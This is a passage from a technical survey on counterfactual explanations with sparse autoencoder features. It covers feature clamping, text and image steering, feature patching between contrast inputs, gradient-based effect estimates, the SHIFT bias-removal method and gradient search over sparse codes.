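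The public could talk to the altered model for 24 hours. In one example from Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model was asked how to spend $10 and suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In another, it was asked for a love story and wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

How much this shows about the feature's meaning is disputed. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature was active. Text with strong activations was nearly always about the bridge, while weak activations also covered other San Francisco landmarks and similar monuments. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that, by the same ratings, text at the feature's median activation was irrelevant to the bridge. On this view, "Golden Gate Bridge" describes only the extreme end of the feature's range.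 Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations affect behaviour most and that very weak ones probably mean little. That is a reasonable defence of the label for strong activations, but it helps less with counterfactuals, which often start from an ordinary coefficient and set it to zero. Clamping the feature at ten times its maximum gives no information about that part of the range.

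### A changed answer and a fresh output

A counterfactual for a given input starts from one factual outcome, makes an edit while holding everything else fixed, and compares the new outcome with the old. The love story about the car has the intended property, but it isn't a counterfactual explanation, because nobody started with a particular love story whose content needed explaining or checked what stayed the same.

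Some less famous experiments by Templeton and colleagues come closer. In one, they gave the model a short Python function that multiplies its two arguments and asked for the result with inputs 1 and 2. The model normally answered 2. When they clamped a feature for addition to five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. The prompt was the same, and the change in the answer matched the feature's label.

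Templeton and colleagues ran a similar test with a feature for errors in code. When they set the feature to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a correct program. When they set it to minus five times its maximum and gave the model a program with a variable misspelled as "rihgt", the model printed the result the corrected program would have produced. With one more input marker at the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the function without the misspelling, although they note that this last behaviour depended on the details of the prompt.

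These are counterfactuals for specific inputs, but the edits are far from minimal. All of them use values that no real input produces, so they don't show whether setting the addition feature to an ordinary value would have changed the answer. Lowering a feature that is already active avoids this problem. For example, when a classifier built on the image encoder CLIP labels a photograph as a blue jay, turning down a feature for blue feathers changes the label to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. A natural reading is that the model would have labeled the bird a nutcracker if it had no blue feathers.

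A single answer or class label is a much better target for a counterfactual than a long text. Language models usually sample words from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same prompt can differ without any edit. Fixing the random seed removes that variation, but after the first changed word, the model continues from a different text and the differences accumulate.

### Edit size and coherence in generated text

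Bhalla and colleagues put several interpretability methods into one framework with three steps. An encoder turns the activation into coordinates that people can interpret, the experimenter perturbs one coordinate, and a decoder returns an activation from which the model continues. An SAE already has both halves. For the logit lens, which reads an activation as a score for every word in the vocabulary, they had to construct an approximate inverse. Once every method outputs an activation, they can compare edits by relative size:

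$$\frac{\|x' - x\|}{\|x\|}$$

The experiments covered ten simple topics, including coffee, chess, yoga and San Francisco, on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The 210 prompts, such as a request for a favourite joke, were open-ended so that almost any topic could fit. An edit succeeded if the chosen word or phrase appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model rated the text's coherence, and its ratings had correlations of 0.71 to 0.94 with human ratings.

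Bhalla and colleagues decode the changed coefficients and drop the reconstruction error, so even the weakest SAE edit moves the activation a substantial distance. SAE edits also had to be larger than logit-lens edits to succeed as often. Dropping the error is probably part of the reason, since it makes the edit larger without moving the text towards the topic. Bhalla and colleagues mainly blame wrong labels. For example, a feature labelled as coffee sometimes responded to beans of any kind.

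Their examples show that the text can break down when the value gets too large. With the yoga feature of Gemma 2 2B clamped to give an edit size of 0.9, the model wrote about a yoga class in a tree in Costa Rica, which is odd but readable. At 1.2, on another prompt, it kept repeating that something "is a sequence". The rater gave the first text a coherence score of 6 and the second a 5, so a small drop in the score can correspond to a complete breakdown. The other methods also produced repetition at high strengths, though only the logit lens and a closely related method repeated words related to yoga.

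The success rate measures whether a newly generated output has the wanted property, but not whether the rest of the output stayed as it would have been without the edit. Preserving the rest is essential for a counterfactual explanation, and a coherence score doesn't measure it either, because a fluent text may differ from the original in every respect.

### Steered texts as treatments in an experiment

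Feldman and colleagues took this problem seriously because they wanted to use edited texts in social science. A researcher might want to know whether a more civil tone makes people more likely to agree with a comment. The ideal experiment would show readers pairs of texts that differ only in civility.

Their method begins with a labelled dataset, such as public comments at city council meetings in California, sorted into civil and uncivil. They look for features whose coefficients differ between the two groups, fit a sparse classifier to rank them, and choose by hand among the best using the published feature descriptions. Then they ask a language model to respond to each text and clamp the chosen feature while it writes. With atoms of length 1, their rule amounts to

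$$x' = x + \alpha\,\|x\|\,v_k$$

and it keeps the reconstruction error. The strength $\alpha$ ran from 0 to 1.2 in 25 equal steps. At the top of that range the added vector is longer than the activation itself.

The experiment covered three datasets, three language models, three layers per model and three features per layer. Each of these 81 combinations used 300 source texts and 25 strengths, for a total of 607,500 generated texts.

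Two checks filter the features. For the first, they measure a text's intensity as the average cosine similarity between its activations and the feature's atom, then fit a straight line to intensity as a function of $\alpha$. A feature scores well if the line is steep, the range is wide and the points lie close to the line:

$$I^* = \frac{|\text{slope}| \times \text{range}}{\text{mean absolute error of the fit}}$$

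Some features had no effect at low strengths and then a sudden effect at higher ones, and others had no effect at any strength. For the second check, another language model rated each text's coherence from 0 to 3. The features are ranked by the product of the two scores.

Middle layers had the highest combined scores in all three models. For Gemma 2 9B, the averages were 1.16 for the early layer, 4.20 for the middle one and 2.25 for the late one. The gain came from intensity, because all three models had slightly lower coherence in the middle layer than in the other two. Intensity is measured with the same atom that the edit adds, so it can show that the text moved along that atom but not that a reader would notice more civility.

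Feldman and colleagues call the results "quasi-counterfactuals", since changing one feature also shifts others correlated with it. A text steered towards civility might also be longer or more formal. Randomly assigning texts to readers doesn't fix this, because the extra differences are part of the treatment. They therefore adjust for each text's other properties using an embedding (a vector that summarises its content) from which they have removed information about the treated feature. Without that removal, the embedding would predict a text's group almost perfectly, leaving no comparable texts across groups. In simulations with a known average effect of 5, the correction substantially reduced the error of the estimates. The outcomes were synthetic, so this supports the statistical method but doesn't show how real readers would react.

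The texts are also responses to the source comments, not edited versions of them, so the natural factual case to compare them with is the model's response at $\alpha = 0$.

### Editing images while the noise stays fixed

Image generators give an experimenter more control over what stays constant. Without an edit, a diffusion model restarted from the same noise reproduces the original image, so any difference in the new image comes from the edit.

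Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *SAEdit*, apply this to the text side of the generator. Their SAE has 65,536 features, about 300 of them active per token, and works on the output of T5, the text encoder of the image model Flux. To find an edit such as "laughing", they compare the coefficients for a pair of prompts like "a woman" and "a woman laughing" and keep the features that grow most. They repeat this for 100 pairs and extract the direction $d$ that the pairs have in common. The edit adds a multiple of $d$ to the coefficients of a single token, for instance "woman", and decodes the result:

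$$x' = \sum_k (c_k + \omega d_k)\,v_k + b$$

Editing one token can make one person in a picture older while a second person stays the same age. The method decodes the changed coefficients, so $\omega = 0$ gives the SAE's reconstruction of the token, which matches the original token only when the reconstruction error is zero.

Kamenetsky and colleagues also make the edit weak in the early denoising steps, which set the layout, and stronger in the later ones, which fill in detail. In their "angry" example, the edit without this schedule also changed the woman's hair colour, necklace and dress. So some of the precision comes from the timing and isn't evidence that the features are disentangled.

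Kamenetsky and colleagues tested six to eight edits on each of 63 images, 432 cases in all, at three to five strengths. In a user study with 390 comparisons, people preferred SAEdit overall 70–93% of the time, depending on the competing method. Among the failures, adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green made it look like a cartoon. The researchers suspect that the SAE can't separate concepts that the image model ties together. This would be a serious fault in a counterfactual explanation, because the effect of the "beard" edit would include the effect of changing gender.

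Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, edit inside the image generator instead. They trained SAEs with 5,120 features on the updates that four blocks of the model SDXL Turbo make to its internal state. To edit an image, they add an atom at chosen locations:

$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + A_{ij}\,v_k$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the position in the image, and $A_{ij}$ is the strength there, which is zero outside the selected region. The original update, including its error, stays in place. The base version of the model, SDXL, runs twice at each step, once with the text prompt and once without, and amplifies the difference between the two. Adding the same atom to both runs makes the effects counteract each other, so Surkov and colleagues add it in the run with the prompt and subtract it in the run without.

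Their benchmark, RIEBench, has 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories, from changing an object to changing the style. The prompts in each pair differ in one respect, as in "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same sentence with a bunny. The images generated from the two prompts start from the same noise. A segmentation model marks the animal in each image, and the experimenters subtract some of the features found in one region and add features from the other. One score measures how far the new image is from the original, and another measures how well it matches the other prompt.

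For a given distance from the original, edits with SAE features matched the new prompt better than edits with neurons in eight of the nine categories. They also did better than moving the whole difference in activations at adjustable strength, although that simple baseline was also highly effective. The exception was deleting objects, where a common failure was that the object reappeared elsewhere in the picture. Position matters because removing a dog feature from one region doesn't prevent a dog from appearing a little further left.

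The procedure mostly selected features from the last of the four blocks to change colour, material, background or style, and from the third block to add or change objects.

### Patch edits in vision models

Generators can at least show the edited image. Most vision models only take images in, and the result of a clamp is an activation that nobody can look at. Gu and colleagues solve this with a separate decoder that turns the patch activations of an image encoder back into a picture. They multiply a feature's coefficient by $\gamma$ and add only the change:

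$$x' = x + (\gamma - 1)\,c_k v_k$$

A $\gamma$ of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the feature, and a negative value makes the activation negative. The edit applies only to the patches where the feature is strongest, using the smallest set that holds at least 80% of its total activation and never fewer than four patches. The comparison image is decoded from the unedited activations, so flaws in the decoder affect both images.

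Setting a feature to a chosen value helps distinguish it from other features that respond to the same images. One feature was active on birds with pale tail feathers, and from those examples alone it could have represented the colour, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. Increasing it made the tail whiter without changing its pose.

To measure how much such pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would score 50%. They used 1,000 features for each combination of four image datasets and two encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. On a dataset of North American birds with DINOv3, the results were:

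| Evidence about the feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A written description | 62.8% |
| Images with high activation | 66.3% |
| Images with high and low activation | 73.0% |
| Images with high and low activation, plus edited images | 74.8% |

Edited images improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. In the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Showing images on which the feature is inactive helped much more.

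Classifiers often use a summary vector for the whole image, but the decoder cannot turn that vector into a picture. To change a feature of the summary vector, Gu and colleagues use gradients to find patch features that influence it, then push the patch activations along a weighted combination of those features' directions. Pushing along the raw gradient ruined the image once the edit exceeded about 1% of the total length of the patch activations, while the weighted combination worked up to about 20%. The combination needed around 32 patch features before it consistently changed the target more, relative to other summary features, than the raw gradient did. An edit that a person would describe as one change to the whole image therefore involves changing dozens of patch features.

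Clamping a feature also doesn't guarantee that it ends up at the chosen value. Gu and colleagues found that patch edits moved the target feature in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, while edits aimed at summary features did so 87.0% of the time. They attribute the gap to limitations of both the SAEs and the image decoder.

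## Patching features from a contrast input

Feature-level patching takes its values from a contrast input, so it addresses the contrastive question of why the model produced this output rather than the one it produces on that input.

### How the patch works

Take the factual sentence "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which a language model should complete with "Bob". The contrast input is the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues, who used sentences like these, patch features in four steps:

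1. Run the model on the contrast input and encode the activation at each token with the SAE. Call the resulting coefficients $\bar c_k$.
2. Run the model on the factual input up to the same layer and encode its activations, which gives the coefficients $c_k$.
3. Choose a set $F$ of features and, at each token, replace the activation $x$ with

$$x' = x + \sum_{k\in F} (\bar c_k - c_k)\,v_k$$

4. Run the remaining layers from $x'$ and compare the output with the output on the contrast input.

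The two sentences have to line up token by token, or the patch would give one word the coefficients of another.

The formula adds only the changes, so the factual input's reconstruction error stays in place. Suppose $F$ contains every feature, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar\varepsilon$ be the activation and the error on the contrast input. The sum is then the difference between the two reconstructions, and

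$$x' = x + (\bar x - \bar\varepsilon) - (x - \varepsilon) = \bar x + \varepsilon - \bar\varepsilon$$

Even a complete patch therefore misses the contrast activation by the difference between the two errors, unless the experimenter patches the error as well.

In the two-atom example, the factual coefficients are 2 and 1, and the score of 1.7 means class A. Let the contrast input have coefficients 0.5 and 3 and the error $(0,\ 0.2)$. Its activation is $(2.3,\ 2.6)$, which scores −0.3 and belongs to class B. There are four possible patches:

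| Features in $F$ | Patched activation | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.9) | 1.7 | A |
| Feature 1 | (1.1, 0.9) | 0.2 | A |
| Feature 2 | (3.8, 2.5) | 1.3 | A |
| Both | (2.3, 2.5) | −0.2 | B |

With this contrast input, the decision changes only if both features change. Clamping feature 1 to zero was enough on its own because zero is further from the factual value than the contrast value of 0.5 is. Both answers are correct because they compare the factual input with different alternatives.

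Patching, like clamping, can produce an unnatural combination of coefficients, because the features outside $F$ keep their factual values. It also can't show how much the output depends on a feature that has the same coefficient on both inputs.

Patching a single feature is sometimes enough to change a model's prediction. GPT-2 small completes "John and Mary were at the restaurant. John gave a glass of water to" with "Mary", at a probability of 74%. Swapping the strongest feature at the token "Mary" in an early layer for the strongest one from the same sentence with "Max" in place of "Mary" makes the model predict "Max", at 73%. The same swap late in the network makes "John" the most likely answer, at 39%, because the model has by then copied information about the name to other tokens, which the patch does not change.

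### Fewer patches than with principal components

Cunningham and colleagues investigated how many features a patch needs. They patched layer 11 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, and measured success by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ used to define total correlation) between the patched model's predictions and the original model's predictions on the contrast sentence. They ranked the features by their effect on this divergence, averaged over 50 examples, using Automated Circuit Discovery, an algorithm that tests how parts of a network affect an output. $F$ consisted of the first few features in the ranking.

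For comparison, they applied the same procedure to principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. SAE features reached a given divergence with fewer patches and smaller edits. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, so the benefit comes from sparsity and not just from having more directions.

However, sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, and the divergence stopped falling at a higher level. This fits the formula for a complete patch, in which the patched activation differs from the contrast activation only because of the two errors. The ranking is also an average, so it describes how the model handles this type of sentence, and the best set for any one sentence may differ.

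### Editing one attribute of a prompt

Principal components are a fairly weak baseline. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) compared SAEs with dictionaries built from labels. They used GPT-2 small and the same type of name-completion sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that appears once (Mary), the name that appears twice (John), and which of the two comes first.

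For each value of each attribute, they computed a vector from labelled prompts. The vector for "Mary" as the single name, for instance, is the average activation over prompts with that property minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{single name} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

To change Mary to Mike, they subtract $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and add $u_{\text{Mike}}$. An SAE has no labels, so they gave it more freedom. They run the model on a contrast prompt that differs only in the chosen attribute, then remove a set $R$ of features active on the factual prompt and add a set $A$ of features active on the contrast prompt, so as to minimise

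$$\Big\|\,x - \sum_{k\in R} c_k v_k + \sum_{k\in A} \bar c_k v_k - \bar x\,\Big\|$$

with at most $n$ features in the two sets together. Finding the best sets exactly is computationally hard, so they used a greedy algorithm. The main test had $n = 2$, which allows the SAE to take out one feature and put in another, just as the labelled dictionary does.

The edits changed several attention heads at once. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information from one token to another. An edit counted as accurate if the model predicted the same next token as it did when the experimenters patched in the full activations from the contrast input.

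The 2024 version of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* reported that SAEs controlled the model less well than the labelled dictionaries. The later version confirmed this for ReLU SAEs, which did much worse, and found that allowing them more features helped only slightly. TopK SAEs, and to a lesser extent gated SAEs (which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly), were competitive with the labelled dictionaries. The earlier result was therefore largely due to the kind of SAE used.

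An accurate edit does not prove that the SAE separates the attributes. An SAE with about 100,000 features could reserve one for every combination of the two names and their order. Exchanging one feature would then produce any edit perfectly, but it would replace everything in the activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction $\hat x$ each edit removes. The share of feature $k$ is

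$$\frac{c_k v_k\cdot(\hat x - b)}{\|\hat x - b\|^2}$$

and the shares add up to 1. In the two-atom example, feature 1 has a share of 0.70 and feature 2 a share of 0.30, so an edit that removes feature 1 overwrites most of the activation. The TopK SAEs remained competitive when Makelov and colleagues considered accuracy and the removed share together.

Patching worked better when the algorithm could choose any active features than when it had to choose those that best matched the attribute's value. This is a problem for explanations because a feature that works well in an edit may not have a meaning anyone can put into words.

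The good results also come from SAEs trained on prompts of the same type as the test. ReLU SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse than ReLU SAEs trained on the task. Two smaller experiments show a similar pattern. In the first, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1714 to the year 17" with a later year. Exchanging two features of task-trained SAEs made the predictions agree with those from the full contrast activations 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. In the second, a four-layer model trained on children's stories read about a child who loved an animal and a sport, and the experimenters tried to change one of the two using TopK SAEs trained on the stories in general. Exchanging two to eight features did not reproduce the full effect of the labelled vectors. The model and task were different too, so the training data may not be the only cause of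 the weaker result. But someone who wants to explain an arbitrary decision will usually have only a general SAE.

Some attributes had hardly any features to patch. One attention head carried both names in its activations, and removing either name changed the model's output by a similar amount. However, the SAEs learned features mainly for the name that appears once. With the best training settings, they had a reasonably matching feature for 85% of these names, but for only 10% of the names that appear twice. The vectors for the names that appear once were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated names. Patching at this head could therefore make the repeated name seem unimportant, even though the model uses it.

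### Estimating every effect at once

An exact patch needs a separate run of the model for each feature. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the embeddings and on three places in each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, giving roughly 600,000 features per token. To avoid that many runs, they use gradients to approximate the effect of each patch.

Let $m$ be the output measure, for example the difference between the log-probabilities of "are" and "is". The estimated effect of changing feature $k$ from its factual to its contrast value is

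$$(\bar c_k - c_k)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial c_k}$$

where the derivative is taken on the factual input. This is the first term of a Taylor expansion: the size of the change times the slope of $m$ at the starting point. It requires one run on each input and one backward pass, the same computation that provides gradients in training. Because the activation is a sum of atoms, the derivative is also easy to get from the gradient with respect to the activation:

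$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial c_k} = v_k\cdot\nabla_x m$$

The estimate is exact for the linear classifier in the two-atom example. The effects are −1.5 for feature 1 and −0.4 for feature 2, and together they lower the score from 1.7 to −0.2, as in the table.

Real networks are not linear, so the slope at the factual input can be a poor guide to what happens further away. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that the estimate is small wherever the gradient is close to zero, even if the activation matters a lot. Suppose a later layer responds to a coefficient only up to 1, so that $m = \min(c_k, 1)$, and the coefficient is 3 on the factual input and 0 on the contrast input. Patching it lowers $m$ from 1 to 0, but the estimate is zero because the slope at 3 is zero. The estimate can also be too large. If the factual value is 0.5 and the contrast value is 3, the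 estimate is 2.5 but the true effect is only 0.5.

Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects on 30 inputs. The estimates were generally good, except in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream, where they were too small. The researchers therefore switched to integrated gradients, which average the slope over ten evenly spaced points between the contrast value and the factual value. In the example with $c_k = 3$, the points are 0, 0.3, 0.6, ..., 2.7. The slope is 1 at four of them and 0 at the rest, so the estimate is $-3 \times 0.4 = -1.2$, close to the true effect of −1.

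### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to find what a classifier relies on and then change it. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), is meant for cases where an unwanted cue predicts the labels so well that researchers cannot detect the problem from the training data.

The experiment trained two linear classifiers to predict a person's profession from a short professional biography, one using the activations of Pythia-70M and the other using those of Gemma-2-2B. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label every training example correctly from gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

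In this experiment, Marks and colleagues set $\bar c_k = 0$ instead of using a contrast input, so each score estimates the effect of removing the feature. They selected the features with large effects on the classifier's accuracy, 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma, and looked at text on which each one was active. One feature responded to words such as "RN" and "nurse", and they kept it. Another responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" more likely, so they removed it. In total, they judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to the profession and set them to zero.

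The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced test set. For gender, 50% is ideal because it means the classifier's answers are unrelated to gender. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy.

| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
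| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Marks and colleagues gave the neurons an unfair advantage by selecting them with labels from the balanced data. The neurons still did worse, because those that carried gender information also helped predict the profession. The researchers retrained the classifier on only the original male professors and female nurses, for whom gender still perfectly predicts profession. The bias did not return, which suggests that removing the features eliminated most of the gender information a linear classifier could use.

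This is good evidence that people can recognise features that carry an unwanted cue, and that removing those features works. It explains less directly why the classifier labelled one particular biography as a nurse's. If the decision changes after the edit, the removed features made the difference as a group. But SHIFT switches off dozens of features on every input, and it doesn't look for the few that would have been enough to change the decision for this person.

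### The choice of contrast

Cunningham and colleagues replaced one name with a new one. Li and Subramani instead swapped the roles of the two names in the same type of sentence. Their factual input was "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", where the answer is "Frodo". A new name brings out features that represent who the people are. Swapping the roles keeps the same two people and brings out features that represent which of them the sentence mentions twice. The first patch helps explain why the model answered "Frodo" rather than "Vanessa", and the second why it answered "Frodo" rather than "Bilbo".

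Experiments without a contrast input involve a similar choice, although it is easier to overlook. To test whether a component matters, researchers often ablate it by replacing its output with a fixed value. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs. Unlike an SAE feature, an attention head almost never outputs exactly zero, so zero ablation can put the model in a state it never reached in training.

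One case from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B shows how much this can matter. An SAE with about 16,000 features had a feature that responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word, as in "Never stop. Never break." To find out which attention head drives this feature, the experimenter ablated the heads of the layer one at a time, on artificial sequences with repeated tokens:

| Head | Change in the feature under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
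|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 looks like the main cause of the feature. Under mean ablation, removing head 3 slightly strengthens the feature, and removing head 2 strengthens it most. Zero ablation compares the normal run with one in which the head adds nothing, while mean ablation compares it with one in which the head adds its average output, which carries no information about the current sequence. The second comparison is closer to what a person asking about the repeated word wants to know. Ablating head 6 reduced another feature, for words in parallel phrases, by about 30% under both methods, so the choice of method does not always change the answer.

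Li and Subramani found that zero and mean ablation usually agree on average. They ablated sets of components in five language models on six tasks and measured the loss of accuracy. In their main setting, the correlation between the losses under the two methods was 0.97 for sets of attention heads and MLP blocks, and 0.80 to 0.86 for sets of neurons. They did not compare the methods on SAE features. Even if the losses correlate highly across many large sets, the methods can disagree about one head and one feature, and counterfactual explanations are usually that narrow.

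### From thousands of differences to a short list

Changing one word in a sentence changes thousands of features. Li and Subramani used SAEs with about 16,000 features on each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, 425,984 features in all. Depending on the example, between 10,700 and 31,100 of them had different coefficients on the factual and the contrast input, an average of about 400 to 1,200 per layer. Patching all of them would bring the model close to its state on the contrast input, but a list of 10,000 changes explains nothing to a reader. Someone therefore has to select which features to patch, and the selection rule becomes part of the explanation.

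Li and Subramani ranked the features with a form of integrated gradients and kept the top 10% for each example, which was still more than 1,000 features. They then tested whether examples of the same task share these features. Features selected in at least half of a task's examples made up only 17.3% of the average example's selection. The figure was 9.4% for neurons, and at least 91% on every task for whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

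The shared features were fairly specific to their task. Removing a task's own shared features reduced accuracy more than removing another task's, by an average of 28.3% of the original accuracy. For neurons the difference was 29.7%, and for heads and MLP blocks it was about zero. Features are thus precise enough to distinguish one task from another, but the list for one prompt often doesn't apply to another prompt of the same kind.

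Name completion was the clearest case. In this task, 256 features ranked highly by estimated effect in at least half of the examples, but when Li and Subramani set all of them to zero, the model still got every answer right. When they removed each example's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from example to example. A high estimated effect therefore does not guarantee that a feature is needed for the answer.

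A short list of features can also leave out most of the effect. Marks and colleagues wanted to label by hand every feature that helps Pythia-70M choose between "has" and "have" after phrases such as "The girl that the teacher sees". To make this manageable, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes were left. The result is easy to follow. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the inserted clause begins and ends, and the rest promote the matching verb form. But with everything else set to its average value, these nodes preserved only 21% of the model's performance.

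Results were similar for the SAE from the ablation experiment on Gemma-2-2B. Removing the 5 features most associated with repeated tokens lowered the model's accuracy at copying them by 2.6 percentage points. Removing the top 50 lowered it by 10.1 points, compared with less than 1 point for 50 random features. Five features are few enough to fit comfortably into an explanation, but removing them had about a quarter of the effect of removing the top 50.

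Ranking features one at a time has another weakness, which exact patching does not fix. Suppose $m = \min(c_1 + c_2,\ 1)$, and both coefficients are 1 on the factual input and 0 on the contrast input. Patching either feature alone leaves $m$ at 1, so each is assigned an effect of zero, yet patching both lowers $m$ to 0. If we instead start from the contrast input and patch in factual values, either feature alone raises $m$ from 0 to 1. A ranking can therefore miss a pair of features that would change the decision together, and finding such a pair requires searching over sets of features.

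## Searching the dictionary for an edit that changes the decision

In clamping and patching, the experimenter picks the features, their values or a contrast input. A counterfactual search has to find both the features and their values, given only the factual input and the desired outcome. In *CounterFlowNet*, Furman, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) list validity, sparsity, proximity and plausibility as aims for the result.

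### The search problem

*FCx* (2026) measures sparsity by counting the input variables that a counterfactual changes. Applying the same count to coefficients, and keeping each coefficient within the range it takes on real inputs, gives

$$\min_{c'}\ \#\{k : c'_k \neq c_k\} \quad\text{subject to}\quad g\Big(x + \sum_k (c'_k - c_k)\,v_k\Big) = y', \qquad c_k^{\min} \le c'_k \le c_k^{\max}$$

Here $g$ returns the model's decision, and $c_k^{\min}$ and $c_k^{\max}$ are the smallest and largest coefficients of feature $k$ in a sample of real inputs. The range limits only partly ensure plausibility, because they don't rule out unnatural combinations of coefficients.

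Trying every possible edit is rarely feasible. A dictionary of 65,000 features contains about 2.1 billion pairs, and the search must also choose a value for each feature in a pair. If the search may only switch off active features, and 50 are active, 1,225 pairs remain. But that search can't find cases where switching on an inactive feature would have changed the decision. Practical methods therefore rely on gradients, linear approximations or a preselected list of features.

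### The price of moving along atoms

For a linear classifier and a single feature, there is an exact answer. Changing feature $k$ by $\delta$ changes the score by $\delta\,(w\cdot v_k)$, so the step that brings the score to exactly zero is

$$\delta^*_k = -\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot v_k}$$

In the two-atom example, the score is 1.7, $w\cdot v_1 = 1$ and $w\cdot v_2 = -0.2$. Feature 1 has to fall by 1.7, from 2 to 0.3, and any further reduction changes the decision to B. Feature 2 would have to rise by 8.5, from 1 to 9.5. If its largest observed value is 3, raising it within the observed range can't change the decision, because the score at 3 is still 1.3. With feature 2 at 3, feature 1 would only have to fall to 0.7, but the edit would change two features, and the total change would grow from 1.7 to 3.3.

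A search that ignores the atoms can move straight to the boundary, in the direction of $-w$. This is the shortest move, with length $1.7/\sqrt 2 \approx 1.2$, and it ends at $(1.75,\ 1.75)$. The edit to feature 1 is 41% longer, but it changes only one coefficient, whereas the shortest move lowers feature 1 by 1.49 and raises feature 2 by 1.06.

The single-feature step is $1/|\cos\theta|$ times as long as the shortest one, where $\theta$ is the angle between the atom and $w$. In 768 dimensions, the size of a common CLIP embedding, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.036, which makes the step about 28 times as long. Most features therefore can't change a decision alone without leaving their observed range. A longer step can still be worthwhile because it makes one clear change instead of a mixture of faint ones.

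### Gradient search on sparse codes

An attention head computes a query vector for each token, and how well this vector matches the other tokens determines which of them the head takes information from. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025), in *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, trained an SAE for each head in a middle layer of the small language model Phi-3-mini and searched over the SAEs' coefficients. They extended the method to other models and tasks in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026).

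The method needs labelled examples of each kind of output. Let $m_j$ be the average code of the examples in class $j$. The 2026 version scores a code $c$ by how much closer it is to the average of the target class $T$ than to the others:

$$P_T(c) = \frac{\exp(-\|c - m_T\|^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\|c - m_j\|^2)}$$

The search repeatedly moves the code in the direction that raises $\log P_T$, then decodes it and lets the model continue. Working out the gradient shows what this does to the features:

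$$\nabla_c \log P_T = 2\Big(m_T - \sum_j P_j\, m_j\Big)$$

With two classes, the search direction always points from the average of the other class to the average of the target class. Every feature whose average differs between the classes changes at every step, so the result is sparse only if the averages differ in few features. The formula doesn't keep coefficients within observed ranges or above zero. It also doesn't use the model's output, so the search may reach its goal in the sparse code without changing the output as intended.

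One test used small mazes described in text. The model had to list the cells of a path, and a program checked whether the path was valid and whether it was the shortest, the safest (with the fewest cells next to a wall) or at least as long as the longest path an approximate search had found. The table shows the percentage of successes for Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Short | Safe | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
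| Examples in the prompt | 29.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Gradient search on the query vectors themselves | 54.0 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Gradient search on SAE codes | 55.5 | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the original code | 56.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 |

Most of the improvement over prompting comes from the gradient search. Using SAE codes instead of the query vectors added 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points across the three models and three kinds of path.

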